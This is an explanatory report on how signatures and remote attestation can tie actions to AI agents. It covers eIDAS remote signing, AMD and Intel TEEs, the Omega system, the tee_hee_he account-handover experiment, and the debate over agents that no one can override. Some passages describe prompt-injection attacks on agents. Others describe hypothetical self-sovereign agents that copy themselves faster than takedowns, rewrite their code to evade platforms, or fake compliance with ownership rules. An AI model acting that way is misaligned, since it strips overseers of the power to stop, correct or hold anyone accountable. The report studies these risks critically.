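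InterSAGE allows the kernel to run as a remote service instead of on the host's machine, so one company can run the agent while another holds the key. Human signers have used this arrangement for years, and European law has rules for it.

### Sole control in European signature law

Article 26 of the EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation requires an "advanced" electronic signature to be created with signing data that the signer "can, with a high level of confidence, use under his sole control". A smart card in the signer's wallet easily meets this requirement. But many providers now keep their customers' keys in their own HSMs and sign on instruction. These providers possess their customers' keys, much as a host possesses the key of an agent on its servers.

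The regulation allows this because its requirements concern who can use the key, not where it is stored. For qualified signatures, the highest grade, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1567* (2025) sets reference standards for providers that manage signing devices remotely.

The technical requirements for such systems are in a European standard, EN 419 241. According to its first part, *Trustworthy Systems Supporting Server Signing*, a remote signing device needs a signature activation module, which runs in a tamper-protected environment and controls when the device may use a key. The standard has two levels of assurance, which the HSM manufacturer Securosys summarises in its documentation:

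- Sole Control Assurance Level 1 gives low confidence that only the signer uses the key. The signer logs in to the provider's signing application, and the application activates the key.
- Sole Control Assurance Level 2 gives high confidence. The activation module authorizes each use of the key, and needs data from the signer to do so.

The difference matters most if the provider itself is dishonest. At level 1, whoever controls the signing application can activate a key without its owner. Level 2 is meant to prevent this. Suppose Maria signs a lease through a level 2 service:

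1. The provider's HSM generates Maria's key when she enrols, and the key stays there.
2. Maria reads the lease and approves it with something only she has, typically a phone that she registered earlier.
3. Her approval produces "signature activation data" for this one signature.
4. The activation module checks the data and, if everything matches, lets the HSM sign the lease.

This works only if the activation data is specific. In one such module, described in a certification document from the German testing organisation TÜV NORD, the data binds together the signer's authentication, the signing key and the content to be signed. An employee of the provider who intercepts Maria's approval of the lease can't use it to sign a loan, because the loan has a different hash. The employee also can't create a new approval without her phone. Making the module skip the check would mean defeating its tamper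 protection and departing from the certified version.

Maria's control is still not absolute. If the provider can register a replacement phone in her name, it can approve documents as her. Malware on her phone might display the lease and submit something else. The law's phrase "with a high level of confidence" allows for such risks, and the EU relies on institutions to reduce them further. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has studied how to combine certification of the signing devices with supervision of the companies that run them.

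By this standard, an InterSAGE kernel on the host's own operating system resembles level 1, because the software that authorizes the signature belongs to the host, which is the party the signer needs protection from.

### What an agent lacks

An operator could already put an agent's key in a level 2 service with an independent provider and a certified module. The module would require activation data from the agent before signing, and the agent would need a secret to produce that data. If the secret is in the agent's memory or files, the host can read it. If it is in a TPM on the same server, the host can make the TPM use it. Either way, the host can use the secret to authorize a signature as the agent, and the certified module will correctly accept the authorization.

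Maria avoids this problem because she carries her phone with her. The provider's administrators can't access it, and she can compare what it shows her with what she meant to sign. An agent has no such second device, because any device it could operate would take its instructions from software on the host's machine. A model run by an outside vendor may be beyond the host's control, but it responds to whatever transcript the host's machine sends, so its response doesn't confirm that the transcript was genuine.

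People also find out about signatures they did not make, for instance from a phone notification. But a host that signed in an agent's name could keep the signature out of the agent's memory.

The operator's phone could serve as the second device. The host could then no longer sign alone, which removes one suspect and may be worth the inconvenience for large payments. But the operator would have sole control, much as in NostrAgent, and a signature wouldn't show whether the agent had proposed the payment.

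European law would describe the result similarly. Under eIDAS, only a natural person can be a signatory. Companies use electronic seals instead, which show that a document came from the company without identifying anyone in it. Article 36, the corresponding rule for seals, requires the company to have control of the sealing data but not "sole" control, presumably because a company acts through several people. When an agent signs with its operator's credentials, its signature is closer to a company seal than to a personal signature, so it can't settle a dispute over which insider used the credentials.

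An outside provider is useful even without sole control. It can refuse payments above a limit and record signing requests in a list that the host cannot edit. Neither measure identifies the sender of a request that looks normal.

The activation module needs a factor that the agent can present and the host cannot. A PIN or a second key won't work, because the host can read or use both. A better candidate is evidence that the agent's declared program is running, and making the request, where the host cannot interfere with it. In *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, Damodaran (2026) proposes that an agent use hardware-anchored evidence to prove that it is running an authorized model and policy. Such a proof requires a TEE that reports accurately on the program inside it.

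## Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing uses hardware that combines a trusted execution environment (TEE), which keeps the machine's administrator out, with remote attestation of the program inside. Together they can tie a signing key to a particular program instead of to whoever runs the server.

TEEs differ in how much software they enclose. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete virtual computer with its own operating system. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes confidential virtual machines as more practical for whole agents because existing software can run in one with few changes. But they also enclose more code, and any of it may be able to use the agent's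 key.

### How a key comes to stand for a program

Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, sets out AMD's version. It treats the cloud provider as an opponent that may run malicious system software or tamper with the virtual machine before launch, and relies on the provider only to keep the machine running. With a key and a challenge added, the procedure goes like this:

1. The host loads the virtual machine's starting contents into memory one page at a time, and a separate security processor on the chip hashes each page. If L is the hash so far, the next value is roughly H(L ‖ page ‖ metadata), where H is the hash function, ‖ means joining data end to end, and the metadata describes the page. The final L is the *measurement*. Changing a single byte of the starting contents gives a different measurement.
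2. The virtual machine starts. The processor encrypts its memory and is designed to stop the host from reading or altering it.
3. The agent's program, running inside, generates a key pair and keeps the signing key in the protected memory.
4. A verifier sends a challenge, a random number for one-time use. The program hashes the challenge together with its public key and requests a report that contains the hash. The request passes through the host in encrypted form, so the host can block it but not change it.
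5. The security processor fills in the *attestation report* with the measurement, the machine's settings and the program's hash. It signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret unique to the chip and from the versions of its own firmware.
6. The verifier follows AMD's certificates from the company's root key down to the chip's key, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and recomputes the hash from its own challenge and the public key.
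7. If everything matches, the verifier accepts later signatures from that public key as the program's.

Commercial products already work this way. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes one called Contrast, which combines the challenge with the public key the virtual machine uses for encrypted web connections.

The chip confirms that the measured virtual machine supplied the hash from step 4, but it does not interpret the hash or confirm where the key came from. The verifier has to infer from the program's code that the program generated the key itself and never reveals it. If the code loaded a key that the operator had prepared, the report would look the same, and the operator could sign from a laptop with a copy of it. So the verifier needs to know what the measured program does, in addition to checking that the measurement matches.

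*AgentKernel* (2026) has a kernel hold the agent's key, as InterSAGE does, and offers a TEE as the optional top tier of key storage. Even with the key in a TEE, the host can still request signatures if the software that decides when to sign runs outside the TEE, so the agent's decision-making code has to be inside too.

### Which substitutions a report rules out

*RFC 9334*, an IETF architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in remote attestation. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the judgment to decide what to allow. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

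Evidence can reach a verifier in two ways. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, which returns a signed result that the attester can show to any number of relying parties. In the "background check" model, the attester sends the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. The background check is more useful in a later dispute because the relying party can keep the original evidence and have someone else examine it.

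Any verifier also depends on its own checking code, which has to read complicated data from untrusted sources. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that current verifiers load a separate plugin for each type of TEE, and that a flaw in one plugin can corrupt the results for all types. Its system runs the plugin in a sandbox and includes the plugin's hash in the signed result, so a relying party can see which code evaluated the evidence. A faulty plugin can still give wrong results for its own type of TEE.

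Suppose a small company's invoice agent runs in a confidential virtual machine at a cloud provider, and the bank will pay only if the agent has signed. The bank is both verifier and relying party, and the developer has told the bank which measurement to expect. The fields in the first column are AMD's.

| Field | What the bank checks | Substitution this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| CHIP_ID, with the certificate chain | AMD certified the key that signed the report | A report that ordinary software made up |
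| MEASUREMENT | It equals the expected value | An altered or outdated image of the agent |
| REPORT_DATA | It is the hash of the bank's challenge and the agent's public key | The host's key in place of the agent's, or an old report |
| POLICY | The settings forbid debugging | The right program with its memory open to the host |
| COMMITTED_TCB | The chip's firmware is recent enough | A genuine chip running firmware with known flaws |
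| ID_KEY_DIGEST | It matches the company's own key | The same image launched under somebody else's authority |

The checks depend on one another. If the bank compared the measurement but ignored REPORT_DATA, the host could run the genuine agent, pass on its genuine report, and attach its own public key. If the bank skipped POLICY, the host might launch the approved image with debugging allowed and read the signing key out of memory. The firmware check uses the "committed" version because the host cannot roll the firmware back below it, whereas the "current" version may be a provisional update that the host can still undo.

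How the company rents its server determines what the signature identifies. According to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, a machine reserved for one customer signs with a key unique to its chip, but a shared machine signs with another kind of key. Both kinds trace back to AMD, but IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) explains that the second identifies the cloud provider instead of a chip. The bank therefore could not tell from a shared machine's report which machine produced it.

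The measurement identifies a program, not a running instance of it. Anyone with a suitable server can launch a published image and get the same measurement. Checking the company's ID key narrows this down, but the host can presumably start a second copy of the company's image, which will generate its own key with an equally valid report. The bank should therefore register one key and treat any other as a new signer, even if its report is valid.

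Attestation also leaves timing uncertain. The challenge shows that the chip signed the report after the bank sent it, but the measurement dates from launch, perhaps weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues note that values in a report may be much older than its signature. If an intruder broke into the running agent yesterday through a flaw in its code, the measurement would not have changed, and today's fresh report would still look right. Many TEEs also have to rely on a clock outside the protected area, so the host may have chosen the date that the agent puts on a payment. The bank's own record of when it sent the challenge is better evidence of timing.

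All these checks assume that nobody can forge a report or relay one from a different machine, which is not always true.

### What the measurement covers

AWS describes the launch measurement as a way to validate the initial boot code. The measurement does not include an agent's own code and model, which may load later from a disk or over the network. To cover them, designers have each layer measure the next before starting it. The chip measures the boot software, the boot software measures the operating system, and the operating system measures the agent. Each layer must record its measurement where the next layer cannot alter it. If any layer starts the next without measuring it, the attestation report does not cover the agent.

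With a complete chain, a verifier can establish which orchestration code started, which model weights the agent loaded and which standing instructions it received. The chain does not cover later inputs, such as users' requests, emails, web pages and tool outputs. It also does not show whether the agent's decisions are good. Forough and colleagues note that a TEE will faithfully execute flawed behavior. A model poisoned during training still passes attestation, and so does an agent deceived by a malicious email. In the deceived agent's case, attestation strengthens the finding that the agent signed, but does not help establish who deceived the agent.

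A host may also be able to save a copy of an agent's memory and restore it later, even if it cannot read the protected data. This can erase the agent's record of anything it did in between, such as signing a contract. Forough and colleagues warn that the agent may then appear correctly attested while it works from stale state. Preventing this requires an additional safeguard, such as a trusted counter that only goes up, against which the agent checks its stored records.

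Large models also run on graphics processors (GPUs), which a CPU's TEE does not protect. A host that can access the GPU's memory could read the model's weights or change its answers before they reach the agent. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode with a protected memory region and its own attestation report. Forough and colleagues explain that the GPU cannot anchor the system's security by itself and needs a TEE on the CPU, where measured software checks the GPU's report and sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU. They cite benchmarks in which confidential mode reduced GPU throughput by only 4–8%, and by less with larger batches. If the agent calls a vendor's model over the internet, the agent's attestation covers only its own machine, and evidence about the model has to come from elsewhere.

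### Who can approve a new program

Agents need updates, and every change to measured code produces a new measurement that someone has to tell verifiers to accept. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a verifier's rules or reference values compromises the whole process. A developer who supplies those values already has this power. The developer could release a version that signs whatever the developer sends, announce the new measurement as a routine update, and obtain valid signatures backed by a valid report.

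How visible this would be depends on what happens to the key. Microsoft's *ADR 0010* (2026), a design record for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, sorts agents' keys by origin:

- *Local* keys are in ordinary software storage, and the toolkit gives them no extra trust.
- *Released* keys wait in a key vault, which sends them to a virtual machine once an attestation service has confirmed that the machine meets the vault's policy.
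- *TEE-generated* keys come into being inside the protected machine, and the attestation report contains a hash of the public key.

Microsoft prefers released keys for production on Azure, though it rates TEE-generated keys strongest for keeping a key inside its TEE. A TEE-generated key normally disappears with its virtual machine, so an updated agent has a new public key and the bank must decide whether to accept it. A released key survives the update, and both versions of the agent sign with it, so a bank that checks only signatures can't tell that the program changed. Anyone who can edit the vault's policy can also have the key released to a program of their own. On Azure, Microsoft runs the machines, the attestation service and the vault, which is a problem if the dispute is with the host.

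The record also specifies what the report should contain. The program computes

SHA-256("agentmesh-attest-v1" ‖ len(ID) ‖ ID ‖ len(challenge) ‖ challenge ‖ nonce ‖ key hash)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, ID names the agent, "challenge" labels this particular exchange, the nonce is the one-time random number and the key hash is the SHA-256 hash of the agent's public key. Evidence for one agent, exchange or key then fails for any other. The lengths prevent two different inputs from running together into the same string, as "ab" followed by "c" would otherwise do with "a" followed by "bc".

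The design is marked "proposed" and includes no evaluation. Microsoft acknowledges that someone must keep the reference values current as firmware, machine images and policies change. Under the design, the connection must fail if a service requires attestation and the agent can't provide it, because silently falling back to a local key would defeat the purpose of attestation.

AMD lets a virtual machine's owner approve updates without telling every verifier about each new measurement. The owner signs the expected measurement with an ID key, and the chip refuses to launch anything else under that signature. The attestation report contains a digest of the ID key, so a bank could check that digest and ignore the measurement. This saves work, but it lets whoever holds the ID key decide which software the bank accepts as the agent.

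A verifier that saves the full attestation report for every key it accepts can later identify which program held the key on the day of a disputed payment. A measurement alone shows that the same program is running, but not what the program does, so it can't establish whether the program was trustworthy.

Publishing the source code allows outsiders to read it, but they must still trust the developer's claim that the measured file came from that source. With a *reproducible build*, they can check this themselves, because anyone who compiles the published source with the specified tools gets an identical file and can compute its measurement. Forough and colleagues list reproducible builds among the controls needed alongside attestation, because a backdoor inserted before measurement passes every check. The developer can still issue updates under both practices, but misuse of that power is easier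 to catch, provided somebody reads the new version before verifiers accept it. Both practices help much less with model weights, which nobody can read like source code.

Many developers will not publish their agents. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a compromise in which the TEE measures an open-source wrapper with a safety filter, and the developer then supplies the private agent as secret input. For each exchange, the wrapper obtains a new attestation report with a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. As the design promises, a user can confirm that the response passed through the published filter. But the launch measurement is the same whichever agent is inside, so the user can't tell which agent answered, and the developer could replace it between two messages.

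### Several agents in one confidential virtual machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, the most complete agent design so far, built on AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine has practical limits. Such a machine took about 18 seconds to start in the paper's tests, and AMD's chips support only around 500 per server. A single measurement of the whole machine also doesn't show who supplied which part of an agent.

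Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them with the processor's internal privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level. The software that manages agents, checks their tool calls and keeps their logs runs at the next level down, and the agents and the model run at the lowest. No agent can reach the network directly.

Attestation happens in two stages. In the first, the chip measures the monitor, and the monitor measures the firmware and system software as they load. The system software checks the GPU. In the second, a user sends a challenge, and Omega requests a report that contains the challenge, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a fresh public key. The user then uses that key to set up an encrypted connection and knows which CPU software and GPU are at the other end.

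The second stage repeats for every task. Omega measures the agent's code, the model, any add-on weights and the developer's policy when it first loads them. After each task, it measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these with the earlier measurements in one report. Bodea and colleagues call this *differential attestation*. It ties an answer to a specific question, model and set of rules, whereas a signature from an attested key ties the answer only to the machine. Omega returns this evidence to the user who set the task, so a bank that received a payment order from the agent would need someone to forward the evidence.

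Bodea and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that looks for attacks on mathematical descriptions of protocols. They proved that if a user accepts a task report, a genuine Omega machine had already computed that result for that request with the required components. The proof assumes that the CPU's and GPU's own attestation works and that the connection to the registry of components is secure. It covers the protocol's design, not the code that implements it.

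The performance tests used a language model with 8 billion parameters on simulated websites. With Omega, each step of an agent's work took 5–20% less time than with one confidential virtual machine per agent. Omega was 7% slower than unprotected virtual machines and 36% slower than unprotected containers, a lighter way of packaging software. Bodea and colleagues describe this as matching non-confidential deployments, which is generous. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, though Omega can reuse most of these results. Inputs and outputs added about 0.2 seconds. Microsoft's toolkit allows 200 milliseconds for agents to establish trust in each other, so a system with Omega's timings would have to attest in advance and present an older result.

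Omega's policies also restrict what an agent can do after somebody deceives it. In five kinds of attack, planted instructions succeeded in 90–100% of attempts without a policy and in none with one, although the policy for money transfers relied on asking the user to confirm. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the matching policies, so the tests show that the enforcement works but not whether operators would write the right policies.

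The main reservation is that the prototype did not yet include the separation by privilege levels, and the evaluation also ran without the chain of measurements at startup. Bodea and colleagues estimated that the separation would add at most 0.03% to running time, so the slowdown is probably not a problem, but nobody has yet shown that the separation works in Omega. These two parts matter most for attribution. The chip's report doesn't extend to the software that measures the agents without the startup chain, and an agent that breaks out of its sandbox might act as a neighboring agent if the separation is missing.

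### Tool changes and chains of agents

Some critics think that confidential computing and attestation protect the wrong thing. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, argues that an agent in a TEE can silently acquire new tools, and that a chain of attested agents is impossible to audit without tamper-evident records. In one of Zhou's scenarios, an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its program file has not changed, so neither has the measurement, but the agent can now do things that nobody approved.

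Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's full list of tools, with versions and permissions, in its certificate. Services refuse access if the agent's current tools give a different hash. The check takes under a tenth of a millisecond. For tools whose source is not public, the hash covers only the published description, so a supplier could change what the tool does without changing the hash. The check also depends on an accurate list of the current tools. On an ordinary server the host could present the old list, which is a good reason to compute the hash inside a TEE.

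The criticism is therefore more about what designers choose to measure than about TEEs. In Omega, tools are among the components that must be measured before they influence an agent, and policies can limit an agent to named tools. A program whose measured code allows only a fixed set of tools would also address Zhou's concern, at least until its next update, but an attested agent that can freely install plugins would not.

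The complaint about histories is harder to answer because an attestation report describes one machine and does not record what the machine did or which other agents contributed. Zhou lists twelve attacks and finds that four remain possible without tamper-evident records, including altering the evidence after an incident and shifting the blame along a chain of agents. Zhou compiled the list, so the count means little, but both examples are attribution problems that measuring code does not address.

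Forough and colleagues reach a similar view from a broader comparison. They rate seven systems on nine kinds of protection, though some of the systems protect only a model and not a whole agent. Omega and one other system directly ensure that the intended code ran. Two different systems directly show which component a message or result came from. None does both, and none fully guarantees that its evidence is recent.

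Attestation is harder to rely on when agents delegate through a long chain. Suppose a user's agent delegates to a specialist agent, which calls a tool on a third machine. The user's agent has checked the specialist's attestation report, and the specialist has checked the tool's. Whether the user may rely on the tool depends on what each agent checked for and what authority it passed on. Forough and colleagues found no TEE that supports this kind of reasoning by itself. Even a complete set of reports would show only which code was running at each step. Any agent in the chain could still reword the user's request, which is passed along as ordinary text.

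## An agent with exclusive ownership of its accounts

On 29 October 2024 an agent called tee_hee_he began posting on X, and its developers announced that they could not post as it themselves. They were from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots. The agent ran in a confidential virtual machine on Intel's TDX and had its own X account and Ethereum wallet. The system was designed so that nobody outside that machine could use the account or the wallet, at least for the first week.

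The experiment was a response to accounts such as Truth Terminal, an AI character whose posts reached X through a human operator. According to Nous Research, such an operator may well relay the model's text faithfully, but followers can't tell. A developer with the password can write or delete posts without leaving any sign that a human did it. Promising to forget the password doesn't help, because nobody can verify that the developer has forgotten it.

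### Handing over an account

Giving the agent exclusive ownership of its wallet was easy. The program generated the signing key inside its protected memory and never passed it to an outside service, so if the hardware worked, no second copy ever existed.

An X account is harder to hand over because it is stored on X's computers and the password is only one way to access it. Anyone who controls the linked email address or phone number can request a new password. An app the owner authorized keeps its own access token, and a browser already logged in may stay logged in. The linked email account also has its own password and recovery methods. A developer who gave the agent the X password but kept any of these other means of access could take the account back.

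The program therefore carried out the handover itself:

1. The developers gave it the address and password of a mailbox at the email provider Cock.li. It checked that the mailbox had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it had generated.
2. It logged in to X through a browser running inside the TEE and replaced that password as well.
3. It changed the X account's email address to the secured mailbox, then removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
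4. It obtained an OAuth token that allowed it to read, post and send direct messages. Posting with a token is simpler than operating a browser and less likely to trigger X's checks for unusual activity.

The developers chose Cock.li partly because nobody can recover one of its mailboxes if the password is lost and there is no recovery account.

### What the attestation report certified

Immediately after resetting the password, the program requested an attestation report and put the X username in the field that a program can fill in. A verifier could tell from the report that a genuine Intel chip had measured this program, and from the source code that the program requests such a report only after taking over the named account. The verifier could then conclude that the takeover had happened. The source code has the same role when a report is used to authenticate a key.

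Nous Research wrote that anybody could reproduce the measurement from the public code. But Phala, whose Dstack framework ran the confidential virtual machine, acknowledged in *truth of AI Agent* that the operating system image was not yet fully reproducible. It also hoped that developers would make the agent's own software image reproducible in future. Outsiders could inspect the published files, but they couldn't fully confirm that those files came from the published source.

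Another difficulty was that the developers couldn't publish the configuration file, whose hash appeared in the report, because it contained API keys. Phala offered a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof showed that a file with the right hash named the right software image. It did not cover the rest of the file, which included startup arguments and settings.

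In the report it decoded, Phala assigns three registers to the operating system's kernel and startup files. Oddly, two of them contain only zeros, the value a register has before anything is recorded in it. Nous Research describes a different field as a hash of the whole virtual machine image, which may explain the zeros. None of this suggests that anyone cheated, but a follower in October 2024 still had to take some of what they were told on trust.

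Even a perfect report would have covered only the moment of the handover, because it contained a username and not a public key, and so did not tie any later post to the machine. Seven days after launch, the program was set to print the account's credentials in a debug log so that the administrators could recover the account or pass it to another AI. From then on, they could post as the agent, and the report would still verify. A copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists both a "technically irreversible" transfer of control and a seven-day recovery period for the administrators, which are hard to reconcile.

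### After the launch

According to Phala's timeline, someone issued a cryptocurrency token called $TEE about half an hour after the announcement. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reports that the token's total value approached $50 million within six hours and then fell to $20 million. The agent's first post had given its wallet address, which ChainCatcher thought invited speculation, but the agent's profile stated that it had no connection to any token.

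Phala argued that the attestation data made it easy to verify that the agent had no link with the token. The data let a reader check only the agent's code, to confirm that it did not issue tokens. Attestation has no bearing on whether insiders had bought in early, which was what the traders were arguing about.

X then seems to have suspended the account. The evidence is weak because it comes from *Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, a post by Dead Chain(aka Ethereum) Anonymous User that promotes a token for a rival agent. According to the post, X acted after somebody reported tee_hee_he, and the suspension blocked access for six days. The post includes a certificate dated 3 November, five days after the launch, so the six days may be the time left until the timer was due to release the credentials. The author complained that the agent would be inactive until then and that any human rescue would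 spoil the experiment. The post doesn't say whether the release happened, and Nous Research's announcement came before the release was due.

The agent probably kept running for a while. Its developers were still changing the code on 7 November. *TEE.CEO*, an undated post on Flashbots' forum, describes part of a newer agent as running in TDX "alongside tee_hee_he".

X has suspended other agents. The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025) reports that Bankr, an agent that trades cryptocurrency on its users' instructions, lost its X account and regained it within hours. Bankr remained suspended on Telegram.

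### Who could still interfere

In this experiment, exclusive ownership meant that the developers had locked themselves out of the agent's accounts. They could still turn the agent off, and several other parties kept some power over it.

| Party | Could it act as the agent? | Could it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Only if its chips or certificates failed | Not directly |
| X | Yes, because it controls the account record | Yes, by suspending the account |
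| Cock.li | Possibly, by using the mailbox to reset the X password | Possibly, by the same route |
| OpenRouter and the model's vendor | Indirectly, by choosing the text that the agent posted | Yes, by refusing its queries |
| Phala and the developers, as authors of the software | Only if they had hidden a way in | Only if they had hidden a way in |
| The administrators of the machine | After seven days, or earlier if the hardware failed | Yes, by cutting the power |

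Nous Research disclosed that it relied on OpenRouter, a service that forwards queries to other companies' models. The accounts, the memory and the orchestration code were inside the TEE, but the model that wrote the posts was not. If OpenRouter or the model's vendor had returned text of its own choosing, the agent would have published it from an account that no human could log in to.

X is a different kind of exception, because nothing the agent does can remove X's power over its own records. Nous Research suggested that platforms could run part of their login systems in attested hardware. Agents could then show who had access to an account, though the platform could presumably still close it.

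### Whether an unattested agent is a puppet

Nous Research concluded that an AI without an attestation of exclusive ownership is not an agent but "just a sophisticated puppet". Spelled out, the argument seems to need four premises:

1. If a human can use an agent's accounts, observers cannot tell the human's actions from the agent's.
2. Observers cannot verify a promise not to interfere.
3. An attestation of exclusive ownership shows that nobody interferes.
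4. An agent that cannot show its independence does not have it.

The first premise is usually true, but Nous Research itself describes an exception. If an agent signed every post with a key that only it could use, and followers ignored unsigned posts, the developer could keep the account password and still be unable to pass as the agent. The rival agent in the anonymous post similarly published its messages on Ethereum and used its X account only to copy them, so if the account had been suspended, the agent would have lost an outlet but kept its identity. The agent needs exclusive control of whichever credential its audience relies on, which need not be the account.

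The second premise seems right. A developer can make interference harder, for example by inviting auditors, but a copied password leaves no trace until somebody uses it.

The third is false. tee_hee_he is a counterexample, since its report was compatible with OpenRouter dictating every post. For a simpler counterexample, suppose a developer writes a thousand posts in advance and loads them into a TEE, where a program takes over an account and publishes one every half hour. The program would have exclusive ownership of the account and a valid report, but it would plainly be the developer's puppet. Only someone who read the code or the list of posts would find that out.

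The fourth premise is mistaken because an agent can be independent without evidence that it is. If a developer has an agent's password but never uses it, the agent acts as freely as tee_hee_he did. By the builders' standard, tee_hee_he would have become a puppet on the eighth day, even though the same program was running and perhaps nobody had touched the account.

Strangers still have no good reason to treat an unattested agent's posts as its own when its developer could have written them. This weaker claim is enough for attribution, but it doesn't support the announcement's grander statements about setting an AI free.

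### The case for agents that nobody can override

Suppose two companies that distrust each other let an agent hold a deposit and decide who gets it. The agent's operator could favor one side or take the money, and the losing company will suspect this even if the decision was fair. The suspicion is plausible, since there are reports of developers posing as their own agents. If no human can use the agent's credentials, both companies have more reason to accept the result. Blockchain developers call this credible neutrality, meaning that outsiders can see for themselves that a system favors nobody, including its makers. The operator also benefits, because it can credibly deny having moved the money.

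*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that starts up after its owner's death, takes over a fund, and carries out the owner's instructions indefinitely. Being dead, the owner would have even less protection from a dishonest operator. No relative, court or platform could rewrite the instructions, whereas existing wills depend on lawyers and relatives, who may ignore them. The project is speculative design, which presents a possible future in detail to see how people react. Visitors to its website can draft a will and rehearse it with a simulated agent, but the site never activates one. One participant asked only that the agent keep their social media photos up to date forever and retouch the bad ones.

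Developers may also have a commercial reason. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that depends less on any one platform is harder to suspend or expropriate, and so is likely to earn more over time.

### The case against

Qu and colleagues intend this last argument as a warning. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that pays for its own operation and keeps running without continuing human involvement, and they describe four levels of progress toward becoming one.

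At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing and can end the agent by withdrawing them. At level 2 the agent supports itself, which requires

E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C_op is what it spends in that period on model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Its host can still shut it down. A level 3 agent rents new servers and copies itself onto them. It becomes hard to remove once

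λ_spawn > λ_takedown

meaning that new copies start faster than others can shut them down. If three copies start each day and hosts find and stop two, the number grows. At level 4 the agent also revises its own code and methods when platforms take measures against it.

tee_hee_he had a wallet, but it ran on one machine and relied on its builders to keep it there. Exclusive control of credentials is therefore a long way from self-sovereignty. The two can even conflict. A level 3 agent takes its keys along when it copies itself, and each new host can read them unless the agent insists on attested hardware every time. An agent that spreads quickly across ordinary servers becomes hard to stop and easy to impersonate.

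In April 2026, Qu and colleagues thought no agent had yet reached full self-sovereignty. They cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, and an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Agents have improved a lot since that benchmark, so the economic barrier is probably lower than those figures suggest.

Qu and colleagues worry most that nobody may be answerable for an agent with exclusive ownership of its accounts. Courts currently look to developers, deployers and operators for liability, but after an agent has copied itself and changed its methods many times, it may be hard to trace its actions to a particular person's decisions. Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality so that they could be sued or fined, but warn that people would use this to escape liability. They prefer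 a power to freeze or seize the agent's funds, combined with continuing liability for those who enabled or profited from the agent.

Freezing the funds may be difficult, since the same paper points out that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the blockchain. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, expect control to shift to companies and services around the blockchain. Companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can freeze them, but Ether, Ethereum's own currency, has no issuer that could do this. Websites and data services can also refuse to deal with the agent.

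Hu and Fangting's main subject is an agent whose owner has died. Oversight, correction and liability all assume an owner who is paying attention and whom others can find. A blockchain does not register the owner's death, so the agent continues to trade, and over the years market pressures and model upgrades change its behavior with nobody watching. They call such agents feral. Stopping one could be very hard. In 2016, halting a single faulty program on Ethereum, The DAO, took a disputed change to the whole network. (It did work, which is some evidence that "unstoppable" means very expensive to stop.)

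Hu and Fangting respond with an imaginary technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then look for ways around it. Criminals could use false death certificates to take agents from living owners. An agent could eventually appear to comply by hiring people to stand in for its owner. Stricter identity checks only make a convincing false identity more valuable. Hu and Fangting developed both the standard and the ways around it in dialogue with language models, so their work shows how such a rule might fail but not how often it would.

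Hu and Long put the objection most concisely: "Trust was the safety valve." Franz Kafka trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, but Brod refused, which is why *The Trial* survived. An agent that followed Kafka's instructions would have burned it. An agent that nobody can override will also carry out instructions that a living owner has come to regret.

### Stopping an agent without signing as it

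These arguments are partly about different powers. The companies with the deposit need an agent that no human can impersonate. The critics mainly want humans to be able to stop and correct the agent, and somebody to be accountable for what it does. None of that requires a copy of the agent's key, although several published compromises give humans one.

Timed recovery, as in tee_hee_he, is the crudest compromise. It limits how long a mistake can last, but it gives the administrators full control of the account all at once, and from then on a post could be theirs or the agent's. The announcement mentions releasing only the account credentials. If the wallet key stayed inside the TEE, the agent could still have proved that a message was its own by signing it.

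*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes that humans set limits on agents, under the rule that agents should be "economically capable but never economically sovereign". Software checks each payment against eight conditions, including a maximum amount, a list of permitted recipients, permitted hours and a budget. A payment that fails goes to the owner's phone for approval, and raising a budget requires a fingerprint or face scan. The owner can also freeze the agent, which prevents new signatures but does not recall payments already signed and sent.

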